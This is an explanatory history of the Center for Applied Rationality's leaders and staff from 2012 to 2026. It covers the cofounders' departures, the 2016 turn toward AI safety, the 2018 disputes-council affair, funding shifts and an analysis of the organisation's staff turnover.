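# Leadership and staff changes at the Center for Applied Rationality, 2012 to 2026

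## Who led CFAR from its founding to 2020?

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that teaches techniques for thinking more accurately and acting on the result. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Michael "Valentine" Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012, according to CFAR's *Mission* page. Its standard course, the mainline workshop, is a residential retreat of four to five days, usually for about thirty people. The classes cover forming accurate beliefs, handling intellectual disagreement, and finding motivation that doesn't depend on self-deception, according to the outline on CFAR's *Developing clear thinking for the sake of humanity's future* page. CFAR says it ran about sixty workshops between 2012 and early 2020, with never more than ten or eleven staff.

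CFAR began as a spin-off of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI safe. MIRI's cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about the dangers of AI, and in 2011 Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to do something about it. According to Issa Rice and Vipul Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, CFAR ran a summer fellows programme for MIRI in 2015 that helped MIRI find staff, and from February 2018 the two organisations jointly ran AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), workshops to recruit and train programmers for technical research on AI safety. In its progress report, CFAR (2019) estimated that AIRCS took up roughly a third of its staff time. In December 2019, CFAR's staff took questions from the public in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*,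 where they offered to explain, among other things, why they did so much recruiting for AI research but would be unhappy doing only that.

### The offices and who held them

CFAR's executive director manages the organisation day to day, and its president has the senior title on the staff. The board of directors, headed by its chair, has the final legal say, as in any American nonprofit. By February 2018 Salamon was both president and chair of the board, an unusual arrangement in which the executive director worked alongside a colleague who also headed the board he answered to.

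| From | President | Executive director | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Julia Galef | Anna Salamon | Salamon, Galef, Smith and Critch found CFAR |
| End of 2016 | Anna Salamon | Pete Michaud | Galef steps down; Salamon takes her title and gives Michaud her own |
| 27 February 2018 | Anna Salamon | Timothy Telleen-Lawton | Michaud leaves the post and becomes an adviser |

The dates of the two handovers come from Rice and Naik. The first row is less certain. Galef was president until 2016, according to the *Center for Applied Rationality* entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and CFAR's staff page still lists her among the alumni as "President & Cofounder". Neither page gives a starting date, so she and Salamon may have taken their titles some time after the founding. The other two cofounders, Smith and Critch, held neither office.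 Smith's title was senior instructor and Critch's was curriculum developer.

Job titles also mattered less in a group this small. Staff took turns leading projects, so someone who ran one workshop might work under a colleague at the next.

### The 2016 handover and the turn to AI safety

On 3 December 2016, a few weeks before Galef stepped down, Salamon (2016) announced a new mission for CFAR in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*. It would concentrate on the fairly small groups working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), especially AI safety. She thought the work suffered more from how poorly people reasoned together about AI safety than from a shortage of supporters, so she proposed that CFAR help with the reasoning rather than recruit more supporters.

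In the same post, Salamon wrote that the staff had spent the past few months trying to get "a simple clear mission and an organization that actually works". She compared this to an earlier overhaul of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, that had replaced chaos with an intelligible structure.

Many supporters disliked the new focus. One donor, who said he would probably stop giving, made the best case against it. He argued that if CFAR officially ranked AI risk first, and its staff worked and socialised mostly with people who agreed, they would be tempted to discover and teach only methods of reasoning that supported the ranking. A defender replied that people openly committed to one cause can make plans that depend on each other, which is hard in a group that claims to be neutral. Other readers asked for two organisations, one for AI and one for rationality in general. Salamon guessed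 there was not enough money or staff for a good second one. She promised that the general workshops would continue, partly because CFAR valued an independent community of people interested in rationality and partly because it still needed the fees. CFAR published a formal statement of purpose within about a week, and a reader of *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)* warned that the statement's jargon would put off some of the people CFAR hoped to attract.

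The presidency and the mission were changing in the same fortnight, so the new focus on AI may have pushed Galef out. On 10 December, Salamon replied to a reader who wanted rationality work kept separate from AI. She mentioned that Galef would soon launch a small spin-off under CFAR that would "not have opinions on AI", and suggested it might reassure people who disliked the AI focus. By 14 December, CFAR's team page listed Galef under that project.

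Salamon did not say that Galef was leaving over the mission. In *I'm overdue for a career update!*, Galef (2017) announced in February 2017 that she had left the presidency to write a book and run the spin-off. The post's published abstract contains nothing about CFAR's turn to AI. Rice and Naik list her departure and the turn to AI separately and do not connect them. A disagreement over AI may have played a part, but nobody involved gave it as the reason, and the book and the new project would be enough to explain her departure.

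In July 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, awarded CFAR $1,035,000 over two years. In an assessment quoted by Rice and Naik, it said it had "some doubts about CFAR's management and operations" and had seen only limited improvement over the previous two years. Five months later Salamon handed day-to-day management to Michaud, a former software architect who had joined in October 2015. No evidence shows that Open Philanthropy asked for this change, but Michaud's description of what he came to do seems to address its concerns.

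### Michaud's departure and the year that followed

That description comes from CFAR's letter to supporters, published on 27 February 2018, when Michaud gave up the post after about fourteen months. He wrote that he had joined with the intention of "strengthening and streamlining the organization". He wanted a strong, stable team and far more impact per dollar spent.

Michaud said the job was done, and he could cite CFAR's funding as evidence. CFAR had just finished its most successful fundraiser yet, raising $768,000 from individual donors. Open Philanthropy had renewed its support with a grant that Rice and Naik put at $1 million over two years. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), Critch's next organisation, had given $800,000 for the down payment on a permanent venue, which would let CFAR run more programmes at much lower cost. Michaud's only stated disappointment was that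 the staff could not move in until June or July.

He said he was leaving because the organisation was healthy and well funded, and that he would stay on as an adviser and help at workshops. He attributed the choice of his successor to a staff discussion about what leadership and structure would be best, and did not mention a decision by the board. He also said that a substantial portion of his team had been ready and able to take over, which made his position both privileged and difficult.

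Timothy Telleen-Lawton succeeded Michaud. He had been an early employee and manager at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had attended a CFAR workshop a little over two years before, and had taught at CFAR for more than a year. Michaud called him "thoughtful, courageous, and rigorously open-minded" and praised his management discipline and obsession with process. Michaud thought CFAR would soon stop struggling to survive and that Telleen-Lawton was the person to make it stable. The funding was real, but Michaud was writing to donors as the outgoing director and was unlikely to air his worries, so his praise deserves some discount.

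In 2017, during Michaud's tenure, CFAR set up the Alumni Community Disputes Council, whose three unpaid volunteers, one of them also a CFAR employee, heard disputes and recommended action. In January 2018 a complainant brought the council allegations of abuse by a man who had attended CFAR events and helped at some of them. In April the council advised against banning him. Salamon and Telleen-Lawton, who had been in the job for two months at most, followed the advice. According to the postmortem CFAR later published, neither knew what the allegations were, because the council had left them out of its report to protect privacy.

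In September 2018 three public posts set out the allegations. The council responded with an email that disclosed the complainant's name, treated its narrow advice about access to events as closer to a verdict on the man, and wrongly claimed that the posts contained nothing new. Two days later, on 21 September, Telleen-Lawton disbanded the council. In a statement for CFAR, he provisionally banned the man and apologised. He wrote that where the council had lacked resources and oversight, "that is our fault and not the fault of the volunteer council members".

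In the postmortem, published on 21 March 2019, CFAR's leaders conceded that they should have noticed a problem even without knowing the allegations, because the council's report repeated the man's account of himself almost word for word. They had not made sure that the council researched how to investigate abuse, so it had no policy on when to contact an accused person's other former partners. They also admitted that until recently they had spent little time vetting volunteers and guests, because they had not seen it as a core part of their job.

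The postmortem was candid but late. Telleen-Lawton published it, but Salamon did much of the work behind it. A member of staff later wrote that he and Salamon had put hundreds of hours into the affair and had tried hard not to shade the facts in CFAR's favour. A critic replied that the account was candid in the end, but that CFAR must have known in September some of what it disclosed only in March, including the man's past work for it as a volunteer or contractor, and that the six-month gap invited suspicion.

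The affair also cost CFAR money. CFAR skipped its 2018 fundraiser afterwards and was short of funds by spring 2019. That April, the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, granted CFAR $150,000 with no restrictions on its use (*April 2019*, 2019). Oliver Habryka, who handled the grant, blamed the shortfall on the skipped fundraiser. According to Rice and Naik's summary of his write-up, he expected the money to carry CFAR through the next few months without major cuts.

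The venue probably played a part too. According to CFAR's financial overview, it took in about $2.2 million in 2018 and spent about $2.6 million. About 40 per cent of that spending, or around $1 million, went to buying and renovating the venue, which was roughly $200,000 more than BERI's gift. CFAR had therefore already spent money beyond that gift on the venue when it began its year without a fundraiser.

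Individual giving did not recover, and CFAR did not gain the stability Michaud had predicted. In August 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund recommended a second grant of $150,000, but a private donor gave the same amount before the fund could pay it. The next fundraiser, in December 2019, brought in $225,552. This beat a modest target of $200,000 but fell far short of the $650,000 stretch goal, and was less than a third of the sum Michaud had celebrated two years earlier. The disputes-council affair may not explain the whole drop, since some donors had already objected to the AI focus.

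### Did Salamon lead throughout?

Judging by titles alone, Salamon led CFAR from its founding to 2020. She was executive director until the end of 2016 and has been president since. Her presidency has sometimes been dated from 2021, which is wrong. Michaud wrote in February 2018 that Salamon would "continue in her role as President and Chair of the Board", so she already held both positions by then. CFAR's press kit from Telleen-Lawton's time lists him as executive director and Salamon as president, chair and cofounder. CFAR's current staff page gives no start date for her, so it doesn't support a later year.

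However, titles are weak evidence of who makes the decisions, and in 2019 people close to CFAR were unsure who did. In his case for the April grant, Habryka wrote that Salamon had reduced her involvement in recent years and seemed much less engaged in CFAR's broader strategy. After talking to her, he added a note saying he no longer knew whether this was true.

Salamon clarified her role later that year. She wrote that she had worked closely with CFAR since 2012, for between about 25 and 60 hours a week, and that her part in strategic decisions had varied. She spent much of her remaining time on MIRI, where she was a board member but not an employee. Some of it served both organisations, such as running AIRCS workshops and helping MIRI to hire. She had been less involved under Michaud and saw advantages in that, because he, Duncan Sabien (an instructor and one of the main people behind the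 reorganisation) and others were making CFAR a more functional institution in ways she might have reflexively interfered with. Habryka had come away confused in April because she did not yet know how large her role under Telleen-Lawton would be, though it turned out to be "lots".

She gave this account herself, after donors had read that she was drifting away, so she had some reason to stress her commitment. But admitting that she took a back seat does not make her look more committed, and other evidence fits her account. Sabien listed her as part-time among the people working at CFAR when he left in October 2018, which matches the lower end of her range. Another colleague, on the staff from 2016 to 2020, remembered her as always in a leadership role, in the sense that the others respected her greatly and often deferred to her, whoever was executive director.

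Salamon led CFAR throughout this period, except during Michaud's fourteen months. Nobody outranked her then either, but she deliberately left much of the building of the organisation to other people. Under Telleen-Lawton, she and he shared the work. He signed the apology and the postmortem, and CFAR's tax return for 2020 still lists him as principal officer (CFAR, 2021). She rejoined the strategy discussions and wanted to change the curriculum, CFAR's idea of what rationality is, its relationship to the community around it, and how it ran itself. She expected to stay closely involved for at least another year, but the pandemic halted the workshops before then.

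## What became of the cofounders and the best-known instructors?

Salamon is the only one of the four cofounders still at CFAR. Andrew Critch left in 2014, Julia Galef gave up the presidency at the end of 2016, and Michael Smith, who goes by Valentine, left in 2018. CFAR now lists all three as alumni on its staff page, along with Dan Keys, Eli Tyre and Adam Scholl, who were well known to workshop participants but never held the top offices. The page doesn't include departure dates or reasons. Of the six, only Galef and Valentine seem to have publicly explained why they left.

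### Andrew Critch

Critch helped found CFAR while finishing a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley, and he developed its curriculum. In September 2013 he took leave from a postdoctoral post in Ohio to help CFAR grow. By April 2014 he had moved to New York to work as an algorithmic stock trader. His employer there was Jane Street Capital, according to *Andrew Critch*, a profile by MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Neither he nor CFAR seems to have given a public reason for the move.

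He returned to Berkeley in 2015 to join MIRI as a research fellow. In 2017 he moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. His work there includes open-source game theory, the study of how programs might cooperate when they can read each other's code. Since 2022 he has worked at CHAI about one day a week and spent most of his time running Encultured AI, a company he cofounded, which now trades as HealthcareAgents.

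Critch also founded BERI, which helps research groups working on humanity's long-term survival with their operations. BERI gave CFAR $800,000 for the down payment on a former bed and breakfast in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. In its 2018 *May Newsletter*, CFAR expected the house to save it $315,000 a year if it ran as many workshops as in 2017. At that rate, the savings would have matched the gift in about two and a half years.

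CFAR held its first programme in the house in the summer of 2018, less than two and a half years before the pandemic halted workshops in early 2020. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon (2025) wrote that the venue had been a significant net expense since 2020, because CFAR ran fewer programmes there and few outside groups booked it. The gift looked sensible when BERI made it, but it would save money only if CFAR ran workshops often.

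Besides the money for the house, BERI granted CFAR an unrestricted $600,000 over two years, which CFAR announced in its *August Newsletter* (2018). BERI supplied half of CFAR's $2.2 million income for 2018, according to CFAR's financial overview. That half, about $1.1 million, fits the house money plus one year of the second grant. So four years after Critch left, the charity he had founded was CFAR's largest source of income.

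Critch later helped to organise the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for which he designed a system that combines the judgements of several grant recommenders. The fund gave CFAR $110,000 in August 2019 and $150,000 in November, according to Rice and Naik, and Salamon was still hoping for its support at the end of 2025. The grants don't show that Critch personally steered money to his old colleagues, because several people share the decisions.

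Some people also missed him for his influence on how CFAR reasoned. In the question session of December 2019, Ben Pace, an administrator of the rationality forum LessWrong, asked about the Sequences, the long series of essays in which Yudkowsky set out his approach to reasoning. Pace believed that all of CFAR's founding staff had read them and shared their standards of evidence. At recent events, he guessed, at least a quarter of the people attending had not, and he was no longer sure about the staff. One participant in the discussion replied that the "linchpin of early CFAR's standard of good shared epistemics" was probably Critch. ("Epistemics" is the community's word for habits of forming beliefs.)

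That is one person's recollection, more than five years later. CFAR's answers to Pace support part of it. Of nine staff, five had read the Sequences and been deeply shaped by them, two had read about a third, and two had read little. But Critch's leaving did not cause the wider range of guests. According to a reply in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*, many guests had not read the Sequences even at the first paid workshops in 2013, when he was still there. CFAR had wanted the workshops to work for people such as police officers and Spanish teachers.

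### Julia Galef

Galef left the presidency to write a book and run a new project, at first called Convergence. In a December 2016 comment under *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon wrote that Galef would host "double crux" conversations between effective altruists and sympathetic people in technology and academia. In double crux, a technique CFAR taught for handling disagreements, two people look for a point on which both their views depend, so that settling it would change one of their minds.

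Salamon gave no reason why Convergence would have no opinions on AI, apart from the reassurance it might give people who disliked the AI focus. The rule suits the project because people who disagree will more easily trust the host of their arguments if the host's organisation hasn't taken a side, and CFAR had taken one that same week.

By March 2017 Galef was calling Convergence the Update Project. She later confirmed the name change to Naik and said the focus had "shifted a bit". The new purpose was to help decision-makers form more accurate views, especially about how to do a great deal of good. This audience was more select than the original one, and the project now sounded more like advice to influential people than a series of debates. Open Philanthropy paid for some of the work. Rice and Naik cite a list of its funding outside ordinary grants but give no amount.

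It is unclear exactly when she left CFAR altogether, because Convergence was to start out under CFAR, and Salamon implied by "for now" that it would eventually separate.

Galef's book *The Scout Mindset* came out in 2021. She contrasts the soldier, who treats a challenge to a belief as an attack to defend against, with the scout, who wants an accurate picture even when it is unwelcome. Most people reason in both ways at different times. She argues that good judgement depends less on intelligence or knowing the names of biases than on wanting to see what is true.

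In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon gave CFAR some of the credit for Galef's "excellent book". She listed it, along with some contributions to university classes, as a result of CFAR's early aim to "raise the sanity waterline", which meant making large numbers of people somewhat more reasonable. The claim is partly fair. Galef had led CFAR for years before she wrote the book, and the scout's attitude is close to what the workshops tried to teach. But she published it more than four years after stepping down, long after CFAR had turned to a narrower audience. Salamon mentioned the book while listing reasons for donating that no longer apply, since CFAR now makes no active effort to reach the wider public.

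### Michael "Valentine" Smith

Valentine was CFAR's senior instructor and posted its 2017 retrospective to LessWrong at the end of that year. A month later he began publishing his own essays there. The first, *Kenshō*, was named after a Zen term for an initial glimpse of awakening, and in it he stated as fact that he had experienced enlightenment the previous September. The essay drew 299 comments, more than any of his other posts on the site.

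Valentine published two more posts in February 2018. *The Intelligent Social Web* compared everyday life to improvised theatre. People play the parts others expect of them, and find it hard to change because everyone else keeps prompting them to play the old part. *Mythic Mode* was about deliberately using myth and story as a way of thinking. Rice and Naik judged that Valentine was writing in a personal capacity. They noted that CFAR had not officially discussed kenshō, though its people seemed to be talking about it among themselves.

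Readers worried about what Valentine would accept as evidence. Pace recalled in 2019 that Oliver Habryka had asked Valentine for proof that an outsider could check. Habryka argued that anyone can say a mental technique transformed their life, so a listener who hears only that the speaker feels much better can't tell the good techniques from the useless ones. Valentine seemed genuinely confused by the request, which alarmed Pace. Pace expected that if Valentine had stayed, he would have drifted into a "closed epistemic bubble" and pulled CFAR a good way in with him.

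Others in the discussion thought this was too harsh, or at least incomplete. Someone replied that the confusion arose because Valentine had misunderstood what Habryka was asking. Pace had also wondered why nobody inside CFAR pushed back, and a former employee who worked there from 2015 to 2018 answered that some people did, and that the staff had argued about it for quite a while. In another reply, someone predicted that Valentine and Michaud would "laugh hard and despairingly" at the idea that they had fitted in without friction. Pace himself thought several of the essays were pretty great. The writer Kaj Sotala said he probably wouldn't have started his own series on the mind as a collection of interacting agents if he hadn't talked with Valentine and discussed Valentine's posts.

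Valentine had spent about a decade trying to save the world before he helped found CFAR. By October 2018 he was no longer on the full-time staff. On his LessWrong profile, he writes that he left "to seriously purify my mind & being". Neither he nor Salamon has attributed his departure to the essays.

CFAR also made a public statement about him in 2018. Salamon quoted it in *What's going on at CFAR?* as saying that he would hold no staff or volunteer role in future but remained a welcome member of the alumni community. She did not repeat any reason for the decision. She mentioned the decision because she was thinking of reversing it, and felt that CFAR should announce a reversal as publicly as it had announced the original decision.

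Valentine posted nothing on LessWrong for more than three years after May 2018. When he returned, part of his writing addressed the fear that had drawn many people to CFAR. He writes on his profile that he recognised in 2020 that dread of the apocalypse worked on him "like an addictive drug", and that he tried to give it up all at once. In *Here's the exit.* (2022), which drew 178 comments, he urged readers consumed by dread about AI to consider that they might be caught in something similar. His most popular essay on the site, *The hostile telepaths problem* (2024), suggests that people sometimes deceive themselves as protection against someone with power over them who can read their real motives and punish them. He describes his present approach as something like a fusion of game theory and Buddhist Tantra.

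### Dan Keys, Eli Tyre and Adam Scholl

Keys joined in 2012 and handled research and data analysis. He had a master's degree in social psychology from Cornell and had published on the science of human rationality, so he was well suited to evaluating whether the workshops worked. CFAR's best-known evaluation from those years was a longitudinal study of people who attended between February 2014 and April 2015. Keys stayed for at least ten years, longer than nearly everyone else. In May 2022, after niplav asked in *What is Going On With CFAR?* (2022) whether the organisation was defunct, Salamon named him among its part-time core staff. CFAR has since moved him to its list of alumni, and neither he nor CFAR seems to have said why he left.

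Tyre worked on research and special projects, and was interested in disagreements that look impossible to resolve. In January 2019, when he was already only part-time, he led an experimental workshop on double crux at the Bodega Bay house, to which CFAR invited about a dozen alumni. That April the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $30,000 for projects in rationality and community building, in the same round as its $150,000 grant to CFAR. His grant would have let him do similar work independently, which may be why his departure is so hard to date. He has given no conclusive public reason for leaving. CFAR's page still describes his "current focus" as bridging disagreements and passing on tacit knowledge (skill that people can't easily put into words), but this description seems to date from his time on the staff.

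Scholl came to CFAR from politics, journalism and start-ups, and worked there as an instructor and head of odd projects. He began the search for a permanent venue and worked on it until the purchase was complete, then renovated the house with his colleagues Luke Raskopf and Adom Hartell. He also led a group investigation into working memory and "chunking", the way the mind packs several items into one.

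He also taught at AIRCS, where he kept meeting engineers who were unsure whether a sentence such as "this goal is good" could mean anything. He would point to a nearby tree and explain that "tree" can refer to a branch of evolution, the object in front of them or an arrangement of particles, and that people use the word without trouble as long as they keep track of which they mean. He thought "good" needed the same care, though some of the engineers objected that this was philosophy.

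Scholl used that story in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* to defend CFAR against the suspicion that it had become less rigorous about evidence. Much of the suspicion came from circling, a group exercise in which people say what they are feeling towards each other from moment to moment. CFAR had spent a lot of time on it. Scholl said that promising researchers often seemed bad at sensing what a colleague felt, and that early hunches about research are hard to share without that skill, so CFAR went to people who practised it. He conceded that for a while CFAR had employed a few people who seemed to like circling for its own sake and sometimes talked about it in ways he found unhealthy. By 2019 the staff were doing much less of it, partly because Michaud had left. This is a better answer than a flat denial, but it rests on Scholl's impression that experienced circlers become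 good at reading people.

Scholl was still speaking for CFAR in June 2020, when he told readers that the staff were on sabbatical, "reading, and learning and scheming", and had not decided what to do next. In October, when MIRI was considering leaving Berkeley, he said CFAR mostly felt the same way. He left sometime after that, and again neither he nor CFAR publicly gave a reason. Since then he has argued online that AI companies' safety policies do little to slow them down. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon named him as one of two former instructors who had publicly welcomed the return of the workshops.

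## Why did so many staff leave, and what did it cost?

Duncan Sabien started full-time at CFAR in October 2015, the same month as Pete Michaud, and left in October 2018. He later listed, from memory, the people who had worked there in those three years.

| When | Staff on Sabien's list |
|---|---|
| Full-time in October 2015 | Anna Salamon, Michael "Valentine" Smith, Kenzi Amodei, Julia Galef, Dan Keys, Davis Kingsley |
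| Arrived that month | Pete Michaud, Duncan Sabien |
| Full-time at some point in between | Morgan Davis, Renshin Lee, Harmanas Chopra, Adom Hartell, Lyra Sancetta |
| On the staff in October 2018 | Keys, Timothy Telleen-Lawton, Adam Scholl, Jack Carroll, Luke Raskopf and Elizabeth Garrett; part-time: Salamon, Logan Strohl and Eli Tyre |

Of the six people who were full-time when Sabien arrived, only Salamon and Keys were still there when he left, and Salamon had gone part-time. Amodei left first, then Galef, Kingsley and Valentine. Davis, Lee, Chopra, Hartell and Sancetta all worked full-time at some point in between, but none is on the October 2018 list. Counting Michaud and Sabien, eleven of the first thirteen people had gone within three years. Sabien warned that he might have forgotten someone important, but a missing name or two wouldn't change the overall pattern much.

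### How unusual was the turnover?

In the public question session of December 2019, a reader asked why so many of CFAR's initial employees had left. A staff member replied that the median CFAR employee had stayed 2.2 years, compared with 4.2 years for Americans in general, and that seven people, or 32 per cent, had left within their first year. Those figures imply about 22 employees in all. The staff member concluded that CFAR's turnover was unusual, at least by average American standards.

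But the two medians measure different things. The 4.2 years is the American figure for January 2018, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median tenure with current employer was 4.1 years in January 2020* (2020). It comes from asking people how long they have been with their current employer, so it leaves out the time they will stay after the survey. Another participant in the session gave an example: if everyone stayed in a job for 40 years, a survey on any given day would find a median of 20. The participant doubled the American figure to estimate a typical stay of about eight years, or slightly less for younger people, but had found no hard data. CFAR looks much worse against that estimate.

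But eight years is too long to compare with CFAR's figure, because a survey taken on a single day is far more likely to include long jobs than short ones. If an office has two desks, and one person sits at the first for ten years while the second gets a new occupant every year, the office employs eleven people over the decade, and their median stay is one year. On any given day, though, half the staff are in a ten-year job. CFAR's median counts every employee equally, including the seven who left within a year. The American survey misses most people like them, because few are still in the job on the day of the survey.

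A fair comparison with CFAR needs a figure for how long American jobs last, and data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics put a rough ceiling on it. According to the bureau's *Employee Tenure in 2026* (2026), 20.6 per cent of workers in January 2026 had been with their employer for a year or less. Employers must have hired at least that many people during the year, since some new recruits had already left. If a workforce of steady size hires at least 20.6 per cent of its number each year, the average job can last no more than 1 ÷ 0.206, or about 4.9 years. The median is probably well below that, because a few very long careers pull up the average. Workers aged 25 to 34 had been with their employers for a median of 3.0 years, against 4.1 for all workers, so a young staff would tend to have short stays wherever it worked.

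CFAR's own figure of 2.2 years is also unreliable, because it understates how long people typically ended up staying. CFAR had nine staff at the time. If the 22 employees include those nine, which seems likely given how few names Sabien's lists contain, about four in ten of the stays were unfinished, and the calculation treated them as if they had ended that December. If the figure covers only people who had left, it omits Salamon and Keys, who had been there since 2012.

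So CFAR's turnover may well have been high, but these numbers don't show that it was twice the normal rate. Who left seems more important than the rate. Between 2014 and 2018, CFAR had a very small staff and lost three of its four founders, an executive director and its curriculum director.

### The reasons people gave

Salamon answered the reader with several guesses, some fairly cheerful. She wrote that the chance to shape an organisation as a founding employee attracts people whom an established one can't always get. In about 2013 she had also expected many of the staff to "level up" at CFAR and then leave, partly because what they learned would make them better at pursuing their own goals, and they would then ask whether being one more member of CFAR's staff was the best way to do that.

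Salamon also guessed that CFAR's hiring had made it "an unusually difficult place to work" in its early years, though a fertile one. It had deliberately hired people with different outlooks, asking whether each candidate would bring some kind of sanity, culture or psychological understanding that it still lacked. She gave the four founders as an example. She didn't think she had been very easy to work with herself. She had tried to act on views she couldn't put into words, and didn't know how to connect them with a group of other people. She credited Michaud and Sabien, and later Telleen-Lawton and his colleagues, with making things better. She said that for some early staff, CFAR had been "each person having an existential crisis all the time", but that by 2019 it had become more of a plod, which she considered an improvement.

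One cause that Salamon had not foreseen in 2013 was the workshops themselves. Four days at a workshop often helps people, she wrote, but staff who spent too many weeks at them kept changing how they thought without enough ordinary work in between to test the changes. Working at CFAR could therefore develop people in some ways and harm them in others. She had seen a similar pattern in the two-to-three-week summer programme for MIRI. Some participants became MIRI researchers, but most of the least stable people CFAR had dealt with had also attended. For 2020, CFAR planned to replace the programme with repeated shorter workshops, and to try sabbatical months and a different pattern of rest days for its own staff.

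Keys gave a simpler account, in which people who had arrived very excited felt differently a few years later. Some burned out, some had learned most of what they could from the job, and some wanted experiences that were hard to fit around it. Others became excited about different projects for doing good, while CFAR wanted to stay focused on rationality workshops. Keys was tempted to say more but was uncomfortable discussing particular people.

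One reader argued that the staff who left presumably didn't think CFAR was that important, since people who strongly believe in an organisation's mission should find it harder to leave than people who work for a paycheque. The staff member who had supplied the figures disagreed, saying that someone can believe in the mission and still do more good elsewhere, because they are burned out or their talents suit another job. The staff member thought this explained most of the turnover, and that people had not generally left because they thought the mission was doomed. Critch, at least, had not given up on CFAR, since the charity he founded later gave it more than a million dollars.

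All of these explanations came from people who still worked at CFAR. The staff promised in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* to give their individual views, but they timed the session to coincide with a fundraiser, when it can be harder to speak frankly about working conditions.

Salamon was blunter six years later. In *What's going on at CFAR?* she wrote that many of the staff between 2012 and 2020 had made sacrifices for CFAR. They worked 60 or more hours a week, had "distorted social patterns" with people in the rationality community, and bore other heavy burdens and sometimes caused them. Many instructors had "very hard times", which reminded some of them of the troubles of travelling bands. Salamon would panic whenever a serious public discussion cast doubt on CFAR, because she believed that many of the staff would lose heart if even a small, vocal minority said they were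 doing it wrong. She was explaining why instructors now work only part-time, and did not attribute any particular departure to these conditions, but the long hours may help explain the burnout that Keys mentioned.

### Did CFAR lose research?

In the same discussion, a reader worried that CFAR was losing what its staff learned. The personal development workshops this reader usually attended had teachers with more than two decades of experience and probably more than 20,000 hours of practice. The reader thought CFAR's research was hard to pass on, and that if the median employee left after about two years, most of it would be lost and nobody would build up even 10,000 hours. That is roughly right for the typical employee, who would work 6,600 hours in 2.2 years at 60 hours a week and 50 weeks a year.

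The staff member conceded that CFAR had lost some research when people left but was not very worried. Because CFAR taught workshops, it had already put much of its knowledge into a form that new people could learn. Departing staff took useful skills to other organisations, and many recruits arrived with relevant practice. The staff member, for example, had spent a lot of time at college reading LessWrong and trying to work out metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean.

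The classes seem to have largely survived the turnover. Roughly two thirds of the material in the 2025 workshops was classic content, according to *What's going on at CFAR?*, though most of the old staff had gone. Research that had not yet become a class may have fared worse. Sabien wrote in 2021 that CFAR had published no substantially new content in his last year there or, as far as he knew, in the three years since. He said he had started or joined several attempts to develop new material, but none had been particularly successful. He had met no resistance, but CFAR had not made new material a priority. Turnover can't fully explain the lack of new content, because it began before Sabien left.

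### What Sabien's departure changed

Sabien's departure was probably among the most damaging to CFAR. He was its longtime curriculum director and wrote its handbook. He was also in charge of the mainline workshops for about his last two years, and was usually their master of ceremonies. Salamon has said he was at CFAR from 2015 to 2019, but Sabien has repeatedly said he left in October 2018.

After leaving, Sabien predicted in a Facebook post that CFAR's direction would change significantly without him. In December 2019 a reader asked the staff about the prediction. Salamon answered, roughly, that "we survived" and that most of the changes someone might have feared had not happened. She then went through the things Sabien had worked hardest to maintain.

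| What Sabien had worked on | Salamon's assessment a year later |
|---|---|
| Making the institution accountable and easy to understand | Better than before |
| Clear communication with staff, and keeping promises to them | Better in some ways and worse in others; probably better overall |
| Starting and ending classes on time | Slightly less precise at mainline workshops; notably worse at AIRCS, at some cost |
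| Revising the handbook | Very little done since he left |
| Polished, coherent classes | Less emphasis, but not obviously worse, and far better than before he arrived |

Salamon added that she wouldn't fully trust her own judgement here, because people often fail to see what they are missing. Her caution was sensible, because she was looking for gaps in the things CFAR had relied on Sabien for. She also said he had left "pretty burnt out".

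Keys thought that mainline workshops had been broadly similar since January 2013, when the staff first basically understood how to run one. Their current structure dated from January 2015, nine months before Sabien arrived, though the main classes didn't take roughly their current form until 2016. The newer team began training instructors in 2019 and was working well by its second workshop, that July. Keys acknowledged that a master of ceremonies affects the feel of a workshop more than most people do, but thought participants were probably influenced more by whoever they got to know best.

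Others emphasized what CFAR had lost. One colleague, who claimed to have been best placed to limit the damage, wrote that CFAR had not replaced some of what Sabien brought, and that covering for him left less attention for other things. Another had noticed little change apart from his absence, but thought he was a better teacher than anyone then on staff.

Sabien objected in the discussion that several of his former colleagues were answering too narrow a question. His prediction had been about strategy, research and internal culture as much as about workshops. He worried that readers of Salamon's list would think he had mainly handled logistics while other people did the intellectual work. He saw the way groups function as a subject to study in itself, including what makes an institution trustworthy and why some people think punctuality matters and others don't.

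Salamon agreed, and said she had forgotten she needed to spell this out. She wrote that when Sabien arrived, CFAR had been a pile of "spaghetti code", a programmer's term for tangled code that is very hard for others to work with. She thought his understanding of institutions was a significant part of why it became an organisation that could train instructors and make use of new staff. If so, Sabien helped make CFAR better able to cope with losing people, including himself. But his prediction about strategy and research went largely untested, because the answers were mostly about workshops and administration.

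### What it cost the staff

In 2021 someone who had worked with CFAR posted a long, anonymous list of complaints about it. Former colleagues disputed much of the list, and one who worked there from 2016 to 2020 said it didn't reflect his experience at all. Salamon also disagreed with much of it but accepted some serious criticisms of her management.

CFAR used "debugging" to mean helping someone work through a personal problem. Salamon could think of at least three people at CFAR who had had a lot of it "sort of forced on them", because it was visibly part of their job or their regular check-ins. She had come to think this was clearly wrong, and noted that ethical guidelines for therapists had long recognised the danger. She believed it was more common in the early years and that Michaud's appointment as executive director had helped quite a bit. If she were starting CFAR again, she would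 most want to change how much she told the staff. She had withheld information, mostly without realising it, as a way of controlling people and outcomes, though she doubted CFAR had been worse than typical organisations in this respect.

Sabien wrote that the staff at one point trusted each other enough to talk safely about very sensitive subjects. He said CFAR then added several new hires without any orientation and expected everyone to stay as open in circling sessions as they had been the day before. Sabien boycotted the sessions for several months, until CFAR told him they were part of the job.

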